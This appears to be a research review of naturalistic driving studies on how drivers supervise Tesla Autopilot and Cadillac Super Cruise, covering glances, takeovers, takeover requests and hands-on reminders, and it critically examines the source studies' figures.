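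Ebel and colleagues compare the 425% with an increase of 263% in their own data, but the two percentages measure different things. Their data cover 10,139 sequences of touchscreen use in more than 100 Mercedes-Benz test cars that employees drove between October 2021 and January 2022. The 263% is the increase in the *odds* that a sequence contains at least one glance over two seconds. In their fitted model, the *probability* of such a glance roughly doubles, from about 28% in manual driving to about 59% with partial automation.

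The Mercedes study still supports the Autopilot result. Ebel and colleagues discarded every sequence in which the level of automation changed, so the longer glances they found can't be specific to the moments around a takeover. However, the finding applies only to people who were already using the touchscreen.

### Why drivers take over

To interpret a glance before a takeover, we need to know why the driver took over. *Driver Behavior and the Use of Automation in Real-World Driving* (2021), a paper led by Pnina Gershon of MIT, sorts the reasons into three groups. Fourteen people each drove a Cadillac CT6 with Super Cruise for a month, covering more than 22,000 miles in total. The researchers counted 5,343 transfers of control in 1,690 trips, though not all of them involved Super Cruise or adaptive cruise control. Automotive News describes the three groups as follows. In a *strategic* takeover,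 the driver wants control for a long stretch, for example to prepare for leaving the highway. In a *manoeuvre* takeover, the driver wants to do something like pass a slower car. In a *control* takeover, the driver adjusts in response to other road users.

Drivers mostly took over to carry out ordinary manoeuvres the car could not yet do by itself, such as changing lanes, or because they felt like driving for a while. They almost never did so because they perceived a risk. Gershon was surprised by how often drivers went back and forth, having expected them to switch the system on when it became available and off when they left the highway. Automotive News gives a mean of 9.98 transitions per trip, which presumably covers only the trips in which drivers used the automation, since the mean over all 1,690 trips would be about 3.2.

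*Takeover Context Matters* (Yang, McKerral and colleagues, 2023) studied the same question by grouping takeovers according to the car's speed, acceleration and steering in the 10 seconds after the automation ended. It used 214 takeovers from eight Super Cruise drivers and 525 from eight Autopilot drivers, all men, in the same MIT project. Each takeover had at least 10 seconds of automation followed by 10 seconds of manual driving, which excludes cases where the driver changed lanes and immediately turned the automation back on. The clustering algorithm started with every takeover as its own group and repeatedly merged the most similar groups, and the researchers decided by eye where to stop.

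| Type of takeover | Super Cruise | Autopilot | What the driver did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 143, at 63 mph | 324, at 63 mph | Little change in speed or steering |
| Braking | 52, at 58 mph | 119, at 52 mph | Slowed strongly |
| Accelerating | 12, at 24 mph | 42, at 26 mph | Sped up strongly |
| Evasive manoeuvre | 7, at 12 mph | 25, at 18 mph | Slowed and steered |
| Right swerve | none | 14, at 14 mph | Turned the wheel far to the right |

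The speeds are group means at the moment of takeover, and the Autopilot groups add up to 524 rather than 525. Normal and braking takeovers make up 91% of the Super Cruise events and 85% of the Autopilot events. "Evasive manoeuvre" describes a pattern of movement and does not mean that anyone saw the driver avoid a crash. With Autopilot, the peak deceleration in these events averaged only 1.6 m/s², less than in the braking group.

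Yang and colleagues searched the minute after each takeover for an exit, which they defined as a link road or a non-highway road. They found one after about 40% of takeovers with either system. In the braking group, the exit came after an average of about 15 seconds, compared with 30 seconds for normal takeovers from Super Cruise and 22 seconds for those from Autopilot. When there was no exit, drivers who braked often ended up in slow traffic soon afterwards. So drivers made a good share of these takeovers for a reason they could see or knew about in advance.

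The low-speed takeovers mostly happened close behind another car. Super Cruise had slowed by an average of 11.5 mph before the accelerating takeovers, compared with 3.1 mph before normal ones, and Yang and colleagues suggest that drivers were overriding braking they did not want. Autopilot showed no such difference in braking, so they point to larger steering movements. This explanation is weaker because turning the wheel is one way to end Autopilot, so some of the steering just before the takeover may have been the driver's own. Interviews provide separate evidence on the reasons drivers themselves give.

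The study also associates takeovers with curves, which preceded 56% of the normal takeovers from Super Cruise and 61% of those from Autopilot. But it counts a road as curved if the steering wheel stays to one side of centre for the whole 10 seconds, so even a very gentle bend would count. Without the same figure for stretches where nobody took over, we can't tell whether curves prompted the takeovers.

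### Looking up for the exit, or watching the road

I think looking up before a driver-initiated disengagement is weak evidence of supervision, because most of these disengagements seem to be planned or foreseeable. A driver who is reading messages with Autopilot on half a minute before an exit has to look up to find the exit, check the mirror and move over. When the automation ends, this driver will have their eyes on the road and a hand on the wheel, as will a driver who has been watching the road all along, so a recording of those seconds barely helps to tell them apart.

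Unplanned takeovers are more informative because the driver has to notice something first, though noticing doesn't always require looking. A driver looking at a phone can feel the car brake hard, look up and press the accelerator, which would appear in the data as a prompt correction of the automation. It is therefore useful to know where the driver was looking *before* the car began to brake. Yang and colleagues analysed the car's movements without the driver's glances, so combining their types of takeover with coded glances would be a sensible next step.

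The strongest evidence that drivers supervise the automation comes from *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot*, an MIT paper that examined 18,928 Autopilot disengagements. Reviewers identified 8,729 "tricky situations" and judged whether the driver anticipated them or responded in time. The paper concludes that drivers maintained "functional vigilance", meaning that they stayed watchful enough to handle the problems they met. This much evidence is hard to reconcile with the idea that Autopilot drivers had generally stopped paying attention.

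But that sample includes only events that begin with the automation ending, so it leaves out hazards that the driver missed and that passed harmlessly or that Autopilot handled. It can show that drivers who acted usually did so in time, but not how often drivers failed to notice that they should act. It also seems to conflict with the Super Cruise study, in which drivers almost never took over because they perceived a risk. The difference may come from the definition of "tricky", since a situation can be tricky for Autopilot without alarming the driver. Super Cruise also works only on mapped highways, where fewer tricky situations should arise.

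*Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions*, a US government study of 120 drivers who each borrowed a car for four weeks, also reached a favourable conclusion. The researchers found no relation between use of the automation and the drivers' secondary tasks (things they did other than driving), and they judged the drivers' behavior consistent with active supervision. The Autopilot owners may have differed from these drivers, or four weeks in a borrowed car may be too short to form an owner's habits. Each glance at a secondary task could also get longer even if the number of tasks stayed the same.

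A better test than takeovers is whether drivers adjust their glances to suit the road while the automation is running, which the Mercedes data let us check roughly. In Ebel and colleagues' model, when a driver uses the touchscreen at more than 100 km/h in manual driving, the chance of a glance over two seconds falls from about 25% on a straight road to 9% in a curve. With partial automation, it rises from about 52% to 65%. Drivers apparently saved their long glances for straight roads only when they were steering.

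Some conditions in that study contain only 30 to 50 sequences, so the rise from 52% to 65% could easily be noise. The lack of a decrease is more interesting. Even if a curve adds no work when the car steers, drivers still have to catch the car's mistakes, and Tesla drivers in interviews cited by Yang and colleagues named curves among the places where they did not trust Autopilot.

Automated lane changes offer another way to separate the two explanations. When the driver steers into the next lane, a look in the mirror is part of the manoeuvre. Super Cruise can change lanes whether or not the driver checks the mirror, so a driver who checks anyway is more plausibly supervising. *Do Drivers Pay Attention during Highway-Based Automated Lane Changes* (2024) applies this idea to 12 drivers around Washington, D.C., who each had a Super Cruise car for 10 days and experienced both lane changes they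 commanded and lane changes the system started.

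## Glances and hands when the system ends the automation

Tesla owners looked at the road more after ending Autopilot themselves than they had before. In the same MIT project, drivers looked at the road less after Super Cruise asked them to take over, Gershon, Mehler and Reimer report in *Driver response and recovery following automation initiated disengagement in real-world hands-free driving* (2023). Most drivers had a hand on the wheel within a second and a half of the request, but for about six seconds they kept glancing down at the instrument cluster, the display behind the steering wheel.

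### Fourteen drivers and 265 requests

Fourteen people from around Boston each drove a 2018 Cadillac CT6 for a month between April 2018 and May 2019. All regularly commuted by highway, and the researchers excluded anyone with a police-reported crash or two traffic citations in the past year. Each driver first got half an hour of instruction in the parked car and an hour of practice on the road. An untrained buyer with a worse driving record might respond less smoothly.

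A filter searched the cars' data for requests to take over immediately, and coders checked each one on video. They found 265 in 5,514 miles of driving with Super Cruise, or about one every 21 miles. The number per driver ranged from 0 to 52. A request could come because the car was entering a construction zone, part of the system had failed, or the driver had accelerated beyond what the adaptive cruise control could brake for.

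This count is hard to reconcile with the earlier Super Cruise figures, in which the system started less than 1% of 5,343 transfers of control. The matching car and study length suggest that these are the same 14 drivers. If so, 265 requests would be about 5% of the transfers. The two papers probably classify endings differently, since a transfer in which the driver steers after a request could be counted as started by the driver or by the system.

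Gershon and colleagues analysed the 187 requests for which the driver's eyes and hands were visible and Super Cruise had been on for at least 10 seconds. In 89% of these, the car dropped to adaptive cruise control. In the other 11%, or about 20, the driver had to take over both steering and speed at once.

The article's period after "disengagement" starts at the request. Super Cruise keeps centring the car in the lane until the driver actively steers, and Cadillac tells owners that the car will coast in the meantime. The automation is therefore usually still steering for the first couple of seconds of that period.

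### How changepoint detection finds the stages

The researchers used the frame-by-frame labels to calculate, for each moment, the share of events in which the driver had no hand on the wheel. This share was fairly steady before the request and fell sharply afterwards. They wanted to determine when the fall began and ended without judging it by eye.

They first used a KPSS test, which checks whether a series could be fluctuating around a steady level or a straight trend. The test ruled this out for the hands, the glances at the road and the glances at the cluster. They then used an algorithm called PELT to find the changepoints, the moments when one pattern gives way to another.

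Suppose, as an invented example, that the hands-free share at ten successive moments is 78, 77, 79, 56, 44, 22, 20, 21, 21 and 21%. The method divides the series into stages and describes each stage by its mean. The misfit is the sum of the squared differences between the values and the means of their stages. Adding a stage never increases the misfit, so the method adds a penalty, here 100, for each changepoint and chooses the division with the lowest total of misfit and penalties.

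| Changepoints | Best division of the ten values | Misfit | Misfit plus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | All ten together | 6,261 | 6,261 |
| 1 | First 4, last 6 | 808 | 908 |
| 2 | First 3, next 2, last 5 | 76 | 276 |
| 3 | First 3, then 1, then 1, last 5 | 4 | 304 |

The best division has two changepoints and therefore three stages: a lag before anything changes, a response, and a new steady level that Gershon and colleagues call recovery. PELT finds it without trying every possible division, because it drops candidates that can no longer be the best.

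The number of stages depends partly on the penalty. In this example, a penalty of 50 would give three changepoints. The stages describe the pooled curve, not any one driver. Even if every driver grabbed the wheel in an instant, some after 0.7 seconds and others after 1.4, the curve would show a response lasting 0.7 seconds. Because the curve pools events, a driver with 50 requests influences it ten times as much as a driver with five.

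### The hands settle before the eyes return

The analysis gives the following timeline. The two takeover times are averages from a separate model.

| Seconds from the request | Hands | Eyes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | No change yet | Glances start to shift from the road to the cluster |
| 0.6 | Drivers start to take hold of the wheel | Still shifting to the cluster |
| 1.5 | Most drivers have at least one hand on the wheel, and the share is steady | Frequent glances at the cluster |
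| 1.8 | Average takeover for drivers who already had a hand on the wheel | Frequent glances at the cluster |
| 2.4 | Average takeover for drivers who had been hands-free | Frequent glances at the cluster |
| 6.0 | Steady | Glances at the cluster start to decline |
| 6.1 | Steady | Glances at the road start to recover |

Drivers looked at the instrument cluster before their hands reacted. They began to look back at the road only 4.6 seconds after their hands had settled, and a car at 65 mph travels about 135 metres in that time. The share of glances at the road stayed below its earlier level for the rest of the 10-second window. A researcher who measured only hands or takeover time would conclude that the transition was over after two or three seconds.

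"Recovery" here means a return towards how drivers behaved with Super Cruise on. The study didn't compare their behaviour with their own manual driving, so it can't show when they were as attentive as a driver who had been steering all along.

Before the request, drivers were hands-free 78% of the time and had both hands on the wheel 3% of the time. The hands-free share then fell by about 53 percentage points, to roughly a quarter. Slow responses are unlikely to explain all of the remaining hands-free time, given the average takeover times. Drivers could turn Super Cruise back on within the window, so some may have taken the wheel, restarted the system and let go again.

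### Where the eyes went

| Area | 10 s before the request | 10 s after |
|---|---|---|
| Road | 80% | 69% |
| Instrument cluster | 6% | 24% |
| Down or centre stack | 8% | 3% |
| Everything else, by subtraction | 6% | 4% |
| Road and cluster added together | 86% | 93% |

Drivers' attention fell if only glances at the road count, but rose if glances at the instrument cluster count too, as the last row shows. Neither total is quite right as a measure of attention, because a driver needs to know what the car is still doing but can't see a braking lorry in the cluster.

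The fall in glances down or at the centre stack is the most encouraging figure in the table, because it suggests that drivers were dropping their secondary tasks. But it accounts for only 5 of the 18 percentage points that the instrument cluster gained, while another 11 came from a fall in glances at the road.

Averages can hide differences between events, so Gershon and colleagues also modelled the share of time drivers looked at the road at three points in its distribution. The median fell from 91% to 69%. The 85th percentile, which represents the most attentive windows, fell from 100% to 79%, while the 15th percentile hardly moved, from 58% to 54%. So the request mostly removed long periods of unbroken attention to the road. But the uncertainty range around the 58% runs from 26% to 91%, so a real change among the least attentive windows could easily have gone undetected.

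Drivers also moved their eyes from one area to another 43% more often. In an earlier conference paper with slightly different figures, Gershon and colleagues counted 845 of these movements before and 1,218 after. Averaged over 187 events, that is an increase from about 4.5 to 6.5 movements in 10 seconds, or one extra look away from the road and back.

The 85th-percentile glance at the road fell from 6.63 seconds before the request to 1.77 seconds after it. Glances away from the road did not become significantly longer. In the conference paper, the average glance at the cluster after the request was 0.84 seconds, well below the two-second threshold that researchers use for risky glances. Drivers were making a series of quick checks, which would not show up in a count of long off-road glances.

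When drivers looked away from the road, the chance that they looked next at the instrument cluster rose from 42% to 69%, while the chance that they looked at a mirror or side window fell from 28% to 18%. This drop matters if the driver has to swerve or change lanes soon after taking over.

### Are drivers looking for an explanation?

Gershon and colleagues suggest that drivers look at the cluster for information about the disengagement or the state of the automation. A driver may want to know why Super Cruise is disengaging, or just what the car is still doing.

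Some independent evidence suggests that drivers wanted explanations. General Motors told dealers in *Super Cruise Feature Enhancements* (2018), a bulletin about the same model of car, that customers had asked for more information. It offered a software update with messages in the instrument cluster to help drivers understand why Super Cruise needed to hand back control. The bulletin came out in May 2018, a month after the recordings began, and the researchers don't say which software their cars had.

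But a glance at the cluster may not have been enough to find out why the system had disengaged. According to GM TechLink's *Common Questions on Super Cruise Operation*, drivers of the 2018 CT6 had to press the Super Cruise button within 10 seconds of the disengagement to see the reason. The car then showed one of 15 messages, such as "No Road Information". The six seconds of repeated glances would fit a driver who didn't know about the button and kept searching, but a driver who didn't care about the reason could have glanced the same way.

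Button presses would be a better test, and the cars' data loggers recorded how drivers used the controls. If drivers were looking for an explanation, many should have pressed the button soon after the request. Drivers could also have pressed it to try to restart the system, but the timing and the state of the car should help distinguish the two reasons. Cadillac still directs owners to the button for this information, so researchers could run the same check on newer cars.

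I think drivers were more likely looking at the cluster to check the state of the car. In 89% of the events, the car still controlled its speed but no longer steered, and the cluster is an obvious place to find that out. A driver who wants to turn Super Cruise back on also has reason to watch the cluster, because a symbol appears there when the system is available again.

Some of these glances may also have a simpler explanation. The researchers' "instrument cluster" category includes the steering wheel, and Super Cruise has a light bar on the wheel that flashes red when the driver must take over. Some drivers may therefore have looked at the flashing light, or at the part of the wheel they were reaching for, because they were reacting to the alert and not necessarily looking for more information.

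On later models, drivers may have another reason to look down. General Motors' *Information on Super Cruise Escalation Cancellation* (2022) advises dealers on what to tell Cadillac Escalade and XT6 owners who have trouble cancelling the red alert. The wheel has three touch-sensitive zones, and the alert stops at once when the driver's hands cover two of them. A driver with a light grip may think they have taken over, notice that the alert is still on, and look at the cluster to see what is wrong. The bulletin doesn't cover the CT6, so this reason can't explain the MIT figures.

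### A request that gave no reason

One experiment suggests that drivers look at the display even when it offers no explanation. In *Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving*, Pipkorn, Dozza and Tivesten (2022) studied 30 Volvo employees on public roads around Gothenburg, Sweden. The car appeared to drive itself, but a person in the back seat was driving it with hidden controls. Participants could read or use a phone, so the experiment simulated a higher level of automation than Level 2.

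A request consisted of a tone and the message "Autopilot ending" in the cluster, with a red bar that shrank over six seconds. To take over, drivers held down two buttons for 0.6 seconds while two more bars on the display moved together. The share of drivers' gaze on the road fell from 37% when the request came to 8% one second later. Drivers looked at the cluster at least twice after three-quarters of the requests, and their attention to the road took about 15 seconds to return to the level of manual driving.

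The message did not say why the automation was ending, so a search for a reason can't fully explain the pattern. The display gave drivers a countdown to watch and a button press to complete, which probably explains part of the very low 8%. In the Cadillac study, 69% of drivers' glances were on the road in the 10 seconds after a request, but those drivers had also been looking at the road far more beforehand because they were supposed to be supervising the car. We can't tell how much of the difference comes from the display and how much from what drivers were doing before.

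The pattern in Gothenburg did not change with practice, at least over four requests in about an hour. A month with Super Cruise would better test whether drivers learn what the tone means and stop checking the message, since some drivers had dozens of requests. However, the published analysis pools early and late requests.

Pipkorn and colleagues suggest showing the request in a head-up display, which projects information into the driver's view of the road. They add that a driver could still focus on the message and miss the traffic ahead. A coder would record that driver as looking at the road, so the glance data would improve more than the driver's awareness.

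### What the takeover times measure

Hands-free drivers took over in 2.4 seconds on average, compared with 1.8 seconds for drivers who already had at least one hand on the wheel. The extra 0.6 seconds seems about right for the time it takes to move a hand to the wheel. At 65 mph, the car travels another 17 metres in that time.

For the Super Cruise drivers, timing ended when they steered actively enough to change the state of the automation. *Takeover time* is usually defined more loosely. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review, defines it as the time from the request to the driver's first conscious input, and notes that some studies look for a button press and others for hands on the wheel. In *Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions*, the US government study of hands-on cars, Russell, Blanco and colleagues found that among drivers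 who had let go of the wheel and put a hand back within five seconds, the average time to do so was 1.79 seconds. This does not show that they were faster than the Super Cruise drivers, who had to touch the wheel and then steer.

The same study shows that drivers using systems other than Super Cruise also look at the instruments. In 38% of 118 requests made when drivers had no hands on the wheel, the driver's first reaction included a glance at the instrument panel, usually while reaching for the wheel. Many of these requests were only for drivers to put their hands on the wheel, and Tesla drivers similarly look at the display when Autopilot reminds them to hold it.

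It's also unclear whether having their hands off the wheel caused the whole 0.6-second delay. The Super Cruise drivers chose when to hold the wheel, and may have done so where they expected trouble, such as near a ramp. In that case, they would have been readier to steer for other reasons too. The model accounted for some drivers being faster than others, but not for the same driver being more alert in some places. If drivers were hands-free at the request as often as in the seconds before it, only about 40 of the 187 events can have involved a hand already on the wheel.

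However, a German project on hands-free Level 2 driving found that it did not lengthen the time drivers took to intervene when the system reached its limits, according to a report from VDA, the German car industry's association. VDA's explanation is that a monitor that tracks the driver's gaze can keep the driver involved enough to make up for the physical disadvantage of having their hands off the wheel. This doesn't have to conflict with the Cadillac result, because the MIT timing started only at the request and left out any time gained by noticing the problem earlier. A driver who notices early can take an extra half second to move a hand and still respond in time.

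### How much the lost glances matter

Super Cruise kept steering until the driver took over, so the slower response of hands-free drivers did not leave the car unsteered. The 0.6-second delay is therefore less worrying than it would be in a car that stopped steering when it asked the driver to take over. The continued steering is less reassuring about the glances, because drivers were still checking the cluster well after the average takeover, when they were steering for themselves.

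Most of the requests also came in easy conditions. Three-quarters were in daylight, 91% were on dry roads, and only 3.4% were in construction zones or tunnels. Drivers can safely look at the cluster for a few seconds when the road ahead is empty, but might not do so if a car in front were braking. Gershon and colleagues did not examine the traffic around each event or compare different reasons for the request, so their figures can't show whether drivers adapted this way.

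Wang and Zhou analysed more recent data using *time-to-collision*, the gap to the car in front divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A gap of 40 metres closing at 5 metres per second gives a time-to-collision of 8 seconds. In 78.5% of the 2,031 takeovers where the car was still closing in on the one ahead, time-to-collision reached a lower minimum in the five seconds after the automation ended than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, average time-to-collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the automation ended.

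Those are the seconds in which Super Cruise drivers were looking at the instrument cluster. But we can't simply combine the two results, because Wang and Zhou's figures cover takeovers in general, including many in which the driver had already seen the problem and started to brake. Their cameras also faced the road, so they didn't record where drivers were looking.

### Newer cars and larger datasets

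The largest collection of takeovers has the same gap. *ADAS-TO* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), an earlier description of the dataset that Wang and Zhou used, reports 15,659 takeovers by 327 drivers in cars of 22 brands. It labels 13.7% of them as system disengagements, which would be more than 2,000 events, about eight times as many as in the Cadillac study.

However, "system" in that dataset means only that the car recorded no braking, steering or accelerator input from 0.2 seconds before the automation ended to 0.5 seconds after. A driver switching it off with a button would also be counted as "system". If a car keeps steering until the driver responds to a request, as Super Cruise does, the driver's steering would put the event under driver action. Researchers studying requests in these data would have to identify the alerts themselves, and would still need a second camera to study the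 driver.

*Operational Evaluation of a Pre-Production L2 System HMI* (Llaneras, Glaser and colleagues, 2025) followed 27 drivers for 14 months and 354,768 miles with a Level 2 system that was not yet on sale. Drivers responded quickly to both attention reminders and takeover alerts, and the researchers found no sign that they began to ignore the alerts as they got used to them. This eases one worry about the Cadillac study, that a month per driver was too short to show such a change. But drivers can respond quickly and still spend six seconds glancing at the cluster, as the Super Cruise drivers did.

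Gershon and colleagues name Ford's BlueCruise as one of the systems to study next, but their measure of takeover time would need changes to work for it. BlueCruise stays on when the driver makes small steering corrections within the lane, as IIHS explains in *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, whereas Super Cruise stops centring the car. A Ford driver could therefore take the wheel and start steering without changing the state of the automation. To compare the two systems, researchers would need to code the driver's hands on video and time the first touch and the first steering movement separately.

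## A month of hands-on reminders in Tesla Autopilot

Drivers using Super Cruise got a request to take over about once every 21 miles. In a similar month-long study, drivers using Tesla's Autopilot got a reminder to hold the wheel about once every three miles, so these drivers had much more practice responding. Mueller and colleagues examined how the Autopilot drivers' behavior changed with this practice and conclude that they found "windows of opportunity", periods when they could do something other than drive and still respond before the alerts became severe.

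The recordings show fairly clearly that severe alerts became rarer with practice, but less clearly what drivers did between alerts. About half of the mildest reminders went to drivers who already had a hand on the wheel.

### Fourteen newcomers

Fourteen people, 12 of them men, each drove a 2020 Model 3 for a month. They were 25 to 58 years old, and none had used partial automation before. After the same amount of training as the Super Cruise drivers, they drove a total of 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 reminders.

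The number of reminders varied widely between drivers, with a mean of 276 and a standard deviation of 381. Because a count can't go below zero, a spread this wide means that a few drivers account for a large share of the total, so percentages of all reminders describe these drivers more than the rest. To estimate changes over time, Mueller and colleagues used mixed models with an offset for each driver, as in the study of Tesla owners' glances.

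The mileage figures are inconsistent. Mueller and colleagues give a mean of 653 Autopilot miles per driver, or about 9,100 miles for 14 drivers, well short of the reported total of 12,161. If the total is too high, reminders came more often than once every three miles. The comparison between weeks should still hold if the error affects every week alike.

### From a grey icon to lockout

Autopilot's alerts had four stages. The visual parts all appeared on the central touchscreen, the only display in the car.

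| Stage | Display | Sound | Effect on the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small icon of grey hands on a wheel, a request to turn the wheel slightly, a flashing blue light | None | None |
| 2 | The hands turn red and the light flashes faster | One short tone | None |
| 3 | Red hands, with the light flashing faster still | Two short tones | None |
| 4 | Large icon of red hands and a message that Autosteer is unavailable for the rest of the drive | Continuous tone | Slowdown and lockout |

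Tesla tells owners in a Model 3 manual that Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers, becomes available again once they stop the car and shift into Park.

Drivers silenced 3,786 of the alerts (98%) during the first stage. These alerts lasted 3.07 seconds on average and 15 seconds at most. The other 72 escalated and lasted 18.02 seconds on average, long enough for a car at 70 mph to travel about 560 metres.

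Most of those 18 seconds were silent. In the escalated alerts, stage 1 lasted 13.17 seconds on average and stage 2 lasted 3.00 seconds. Stage 4 quickly follows stage 3, and together they averaged 8.87 seconds in the 16 alerts that reached them. Autopilot sometimes cut a stage short, and three times it went straight from stage 1 to stage 4.

The first tone usually worked, since 56 of the 69 alerts in which it sounded escalated no further. A driver looking at their lap can miss a silent icon for 13 seconds but will probably hear a tone. Some drivers may instead have seen the icon and waited for the tone before acting, and the timing alone doesn't show which happened.

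Mueller and colleagues don't report how long a driver could leave the wheel alone before the first icon appeared. Bauchwitz and Cummings (2020), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Tesla Model 3 Driver Assist Functions*, measured this in three 2018 Model 3s on a North Carolina highway. Their test driver let go of the wheel at about 70 mph, moved it as soon as a reminder appeared, and let go again. According to Tesla's documentation, the interval should have been about 25 seconds at that speed, compared with 60 seconds at 25 mph and 10 seconds at 90 mph. The measured interval averaged just over 30 seconds in all three cars.

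With an interval of 30 seconds and a response time of 3 seconds, a driver who moved the wheel only when reminded would get a reminder about every 0.6 miles at 70 mph. The newcomers got one about every three miles. They must therefore have met the hands-on requirement without a reminder most of the time, by steering normally, changing the set speed with a control on the wheel, or nudging the wheel before a reminder was due. The comparison is rough because the older cars ran different software and Autopilot adapts its timing to the driver and the road. Some reminders in the newer cars came within 20 seconds of the previous one.

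### More mild alerts, fewer severe ones

| Week | First-stage alerts per 1,000 miles | Miles per first-stage alert | Escalated alerts per 1,000 miles | Miles per escalated alert | Share of alerts that escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | 3.8 | 4.2 | 238 | 4.6% |
| 2 | 284 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 400 | 1.9% |
| 3 | 328 | 3.0 | 2.1 | 476 | 0.8% |
| 4 | 331 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 667 | 0.8% |

The rates are model estimates for a typical driver, and the last column comes from the raw counts. From the first week to the fourth, the rate of first-stage alerts rose by 26%, with a 95% confidence interval of 15% to 38%. The rate of escalated alerts fell by 64%, with a wider interval of 23% to 83%. The falls in weeks 2 and 3 could each be due to chance.

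The drivers had 72 escalated alerts in total over 12,161 miles, which is 5.9 per 1,000 miles, or one every 169 miles. This rate is higher than the estimate for a typical driver in any week, probably because a few drivers had many escalated alerts and most had few or none.

The rise in first-stage alerts is easier to interpret together with what drivers' hands were doing. In the first week, drivers had a hand on the wheel at the start of 80% of alerts. By the fourth week, the share had fallen to 43%. Applying these shares to the rates of first-stage alerts gives a rough split:

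| First-stage alerts per 1,000 miles | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Hand on the wheel at the start | 210 | 142 |
| Both hands off at the start | 52 | 189 |

The whole increase seems to have come from alerts that began while the driver had no hands on the wheel, which became more than three times as frequent. Alerts to drivers with a hand on the wheel fell by about a third. The exact numbers are unreliable because they combine an estimate for a typical driver with a percentage of all alerts, and because coders couldn't see the hands in about a fifth of the recordings. But these problems can't easily explain such a large change.

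The share over the whole month was 52%, so the average for weeks 2 and 3 must have been about 46%, assuming that coders could see the hands about equally often each week. Drivers therefore made most of the change soon after the first week, which agrees with Mueller and colleagues' view that people learned fairly quickly how Autopilot treats hands-free driving.

Drivers may also have learned to hold the wheel differently. A driver new to Autopilot who gets a reminder despite resting a hand on the rim could start pulling slightly on the wheel. That would prevent some of the alerts that occur with a hand on the wheel, so the hands-free share of alerts would rise without any extra hands-free driving. But hands-free alerts per mile would rise only if drivers let go more often or for longer, or nudged the wheel less often without being prompted.

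### Did drivers respond faster?

Mueller and colleagues report in the abstract of their published paper that people "learned to respond quicker to alerts", which led to fewer escalated alerts. People did respond quicker by one measure, but not by another.

The estimated length of first-stage alerts fell from 3.45 seconds in the first week to 3.00 in the second, and was 3.08 in the fourth. But drivers who were hands-free when the alert began did not put a hand on the wheel any sooner. They took 2.77 seconds in the first week and 2.81 in the fourth, with no significant difference between any of the weeks.

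Alerts got shorter even though drivers' hands reached the wheel no faster. Some of the gain probably came from alerts that began with a hand already on the wheel, which the time to first touch leaves out. In those alerts, the driver only has to learn how hard to turn the wheel. In the first week, such a driver may have gripped it tighter, or turned it too gently for the sensor, before finding a movement that worked. If so, they learned how to operate the sensor and did not necessarily notice the icon any earlier.

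A reduction of 0.4 seconds is also too small to explain why fewer alerts escalated, because drivers usually had to leave the icon unanswered for more than 13 seconds before the next stage. There must have been fewer very late responses. The standard deviation of first-stage alert lengths fell from 2.9 seconds in the first week to 2.0 in the fourth, which suggests that long delays became rarer. Drivers were no quicker to end alerts that did escalate, which lasted an estimated 15.6 seconds in the first week and 16.3 in the fourth.

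The clearest change came after the alerts. In 37% of the recordings, drivers took both hands off the wheel within 10 seconds of the alert ending, after an average of 1.60 seconds. By the fourth week, they let go 1.09 seconds sooner than in the first.

We would expect a driver who holds the wheel only to clear the icon to let go quickly. Pnina Gershon, one of the study's researchers, describes such brief touches as "check behaviors" in MIT Center for Transportation and Logistics' *NTSB Investigation into Fatal BlueCruise Crashes Highlights Opportunity for Human-Aware Technology* (2026). They meet the monitor's threshold without fully restoring the driver's attention. But a driver who was already watching the road could also nudge the wheel and let go, since Autopilot required only a nudge. Letting go quickly is good evidence that drivers were only complying with the request about their hands,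 but we also need to know where they were looking to tell whether they were supervising the car.

### Where drivers looked

| Area, first-stage alerts | 10 s before | During the alert | 10 s after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road, mirrors and side windows | 77% | 56% | 74% |
| Display | 12% | 32% | about 17% |
| Down or over the shoulder | 11% | 12% | 9% |

The display figure for the last period comes from subtraction. Drivers looked at the road less during an alert because they were looking at the display, where the icon was. A first-stage alert lasts about three seconds, so 32% is roughly one second of looking at the display, long enough to read the icon or check that it has gone. Bauchwitz and Cummings warn that a driver may concentrate too much on clearing the alert. Here, drivers looked at the road for about 0.6 seconds less during each alert, which seems a small loss if they watched the road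 more carefully afterwards.

Drivers spent a slightly smaller share of their time looking at the road in the 10 seconds after an alert than in the 10 seconds before. This is not very surprising, since Autopilot did not monitor drivers' eyes.

The reminders hardly changed how much time drivers spent on activities unrelated to driving, either. That share was an estimated 26% before first-stage alerts and 23% after them. For the louder, escalated alerts, it was 49% before and 47% after. If the escalated alerts made drivers put down their phones, the effect was too small or too brief to appear in these averages.

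The category "unrelated to driving" includes some harmless talk and leaves out some real distraction. Drivers handled something, such as a phone, food or a hairbrush, in 46% of the recordings. They talked in 16%, and a conversation with a passenger counts the same as a hands-free phone call. Any use of the touchscreen counts as related to driving, even choosing music.

The trend over the month depends on whether glances at the display count as looking away from the road. Around first-stage alerts, the share of time that drivers spent looking down or over the shoulder rose by 9 percentage points between the first week and the fourth. IIHS summarises this as drivers looking away from the road more often. However, the share of time spent looking at the display fell by 8 points over the same period, so drivers mostly moved their off-road glances from the display to somewhere else, and the share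 of time spent looking at the road can have changed by only about one point.

That is still a change for the worse if drivers were now looking at a phone in their lap, which is lower than the display and gives no information about Autopilot. But it would be natural for newcomers to study an unfamiliar touchscreen in the first week and lose interest by the fourth. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't separate learning about Autopilot from learning about the car.

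Coders could see the driver's eyes in only 30 of the 72 escalated alerts. In those, drivers looked at the road 62% of the time before the alert, 45% during it and 50% after it, but none of these differences is statistically significant. The more informative result is that drivers were already looking at the road less before escalated alerts than before first-stage ones. Over the whole recording, the gap was 18 percentage points.

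### Nudges, thumbs and knees

Autopilot accepted several responses as proof that the driver was attentive.

| How the driver silenced the alert | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Moved the wheel by hand | 2,424 | 63% |
| Rolled a scroll wheel on the steering wheel | 554 | 14% |
| Moved the wheel with a knee or another part of the body | 126 | 3% |
| Pressed a stalk | 21 | 0.5% |
| Coders couldn't tell | 733 | 19% |

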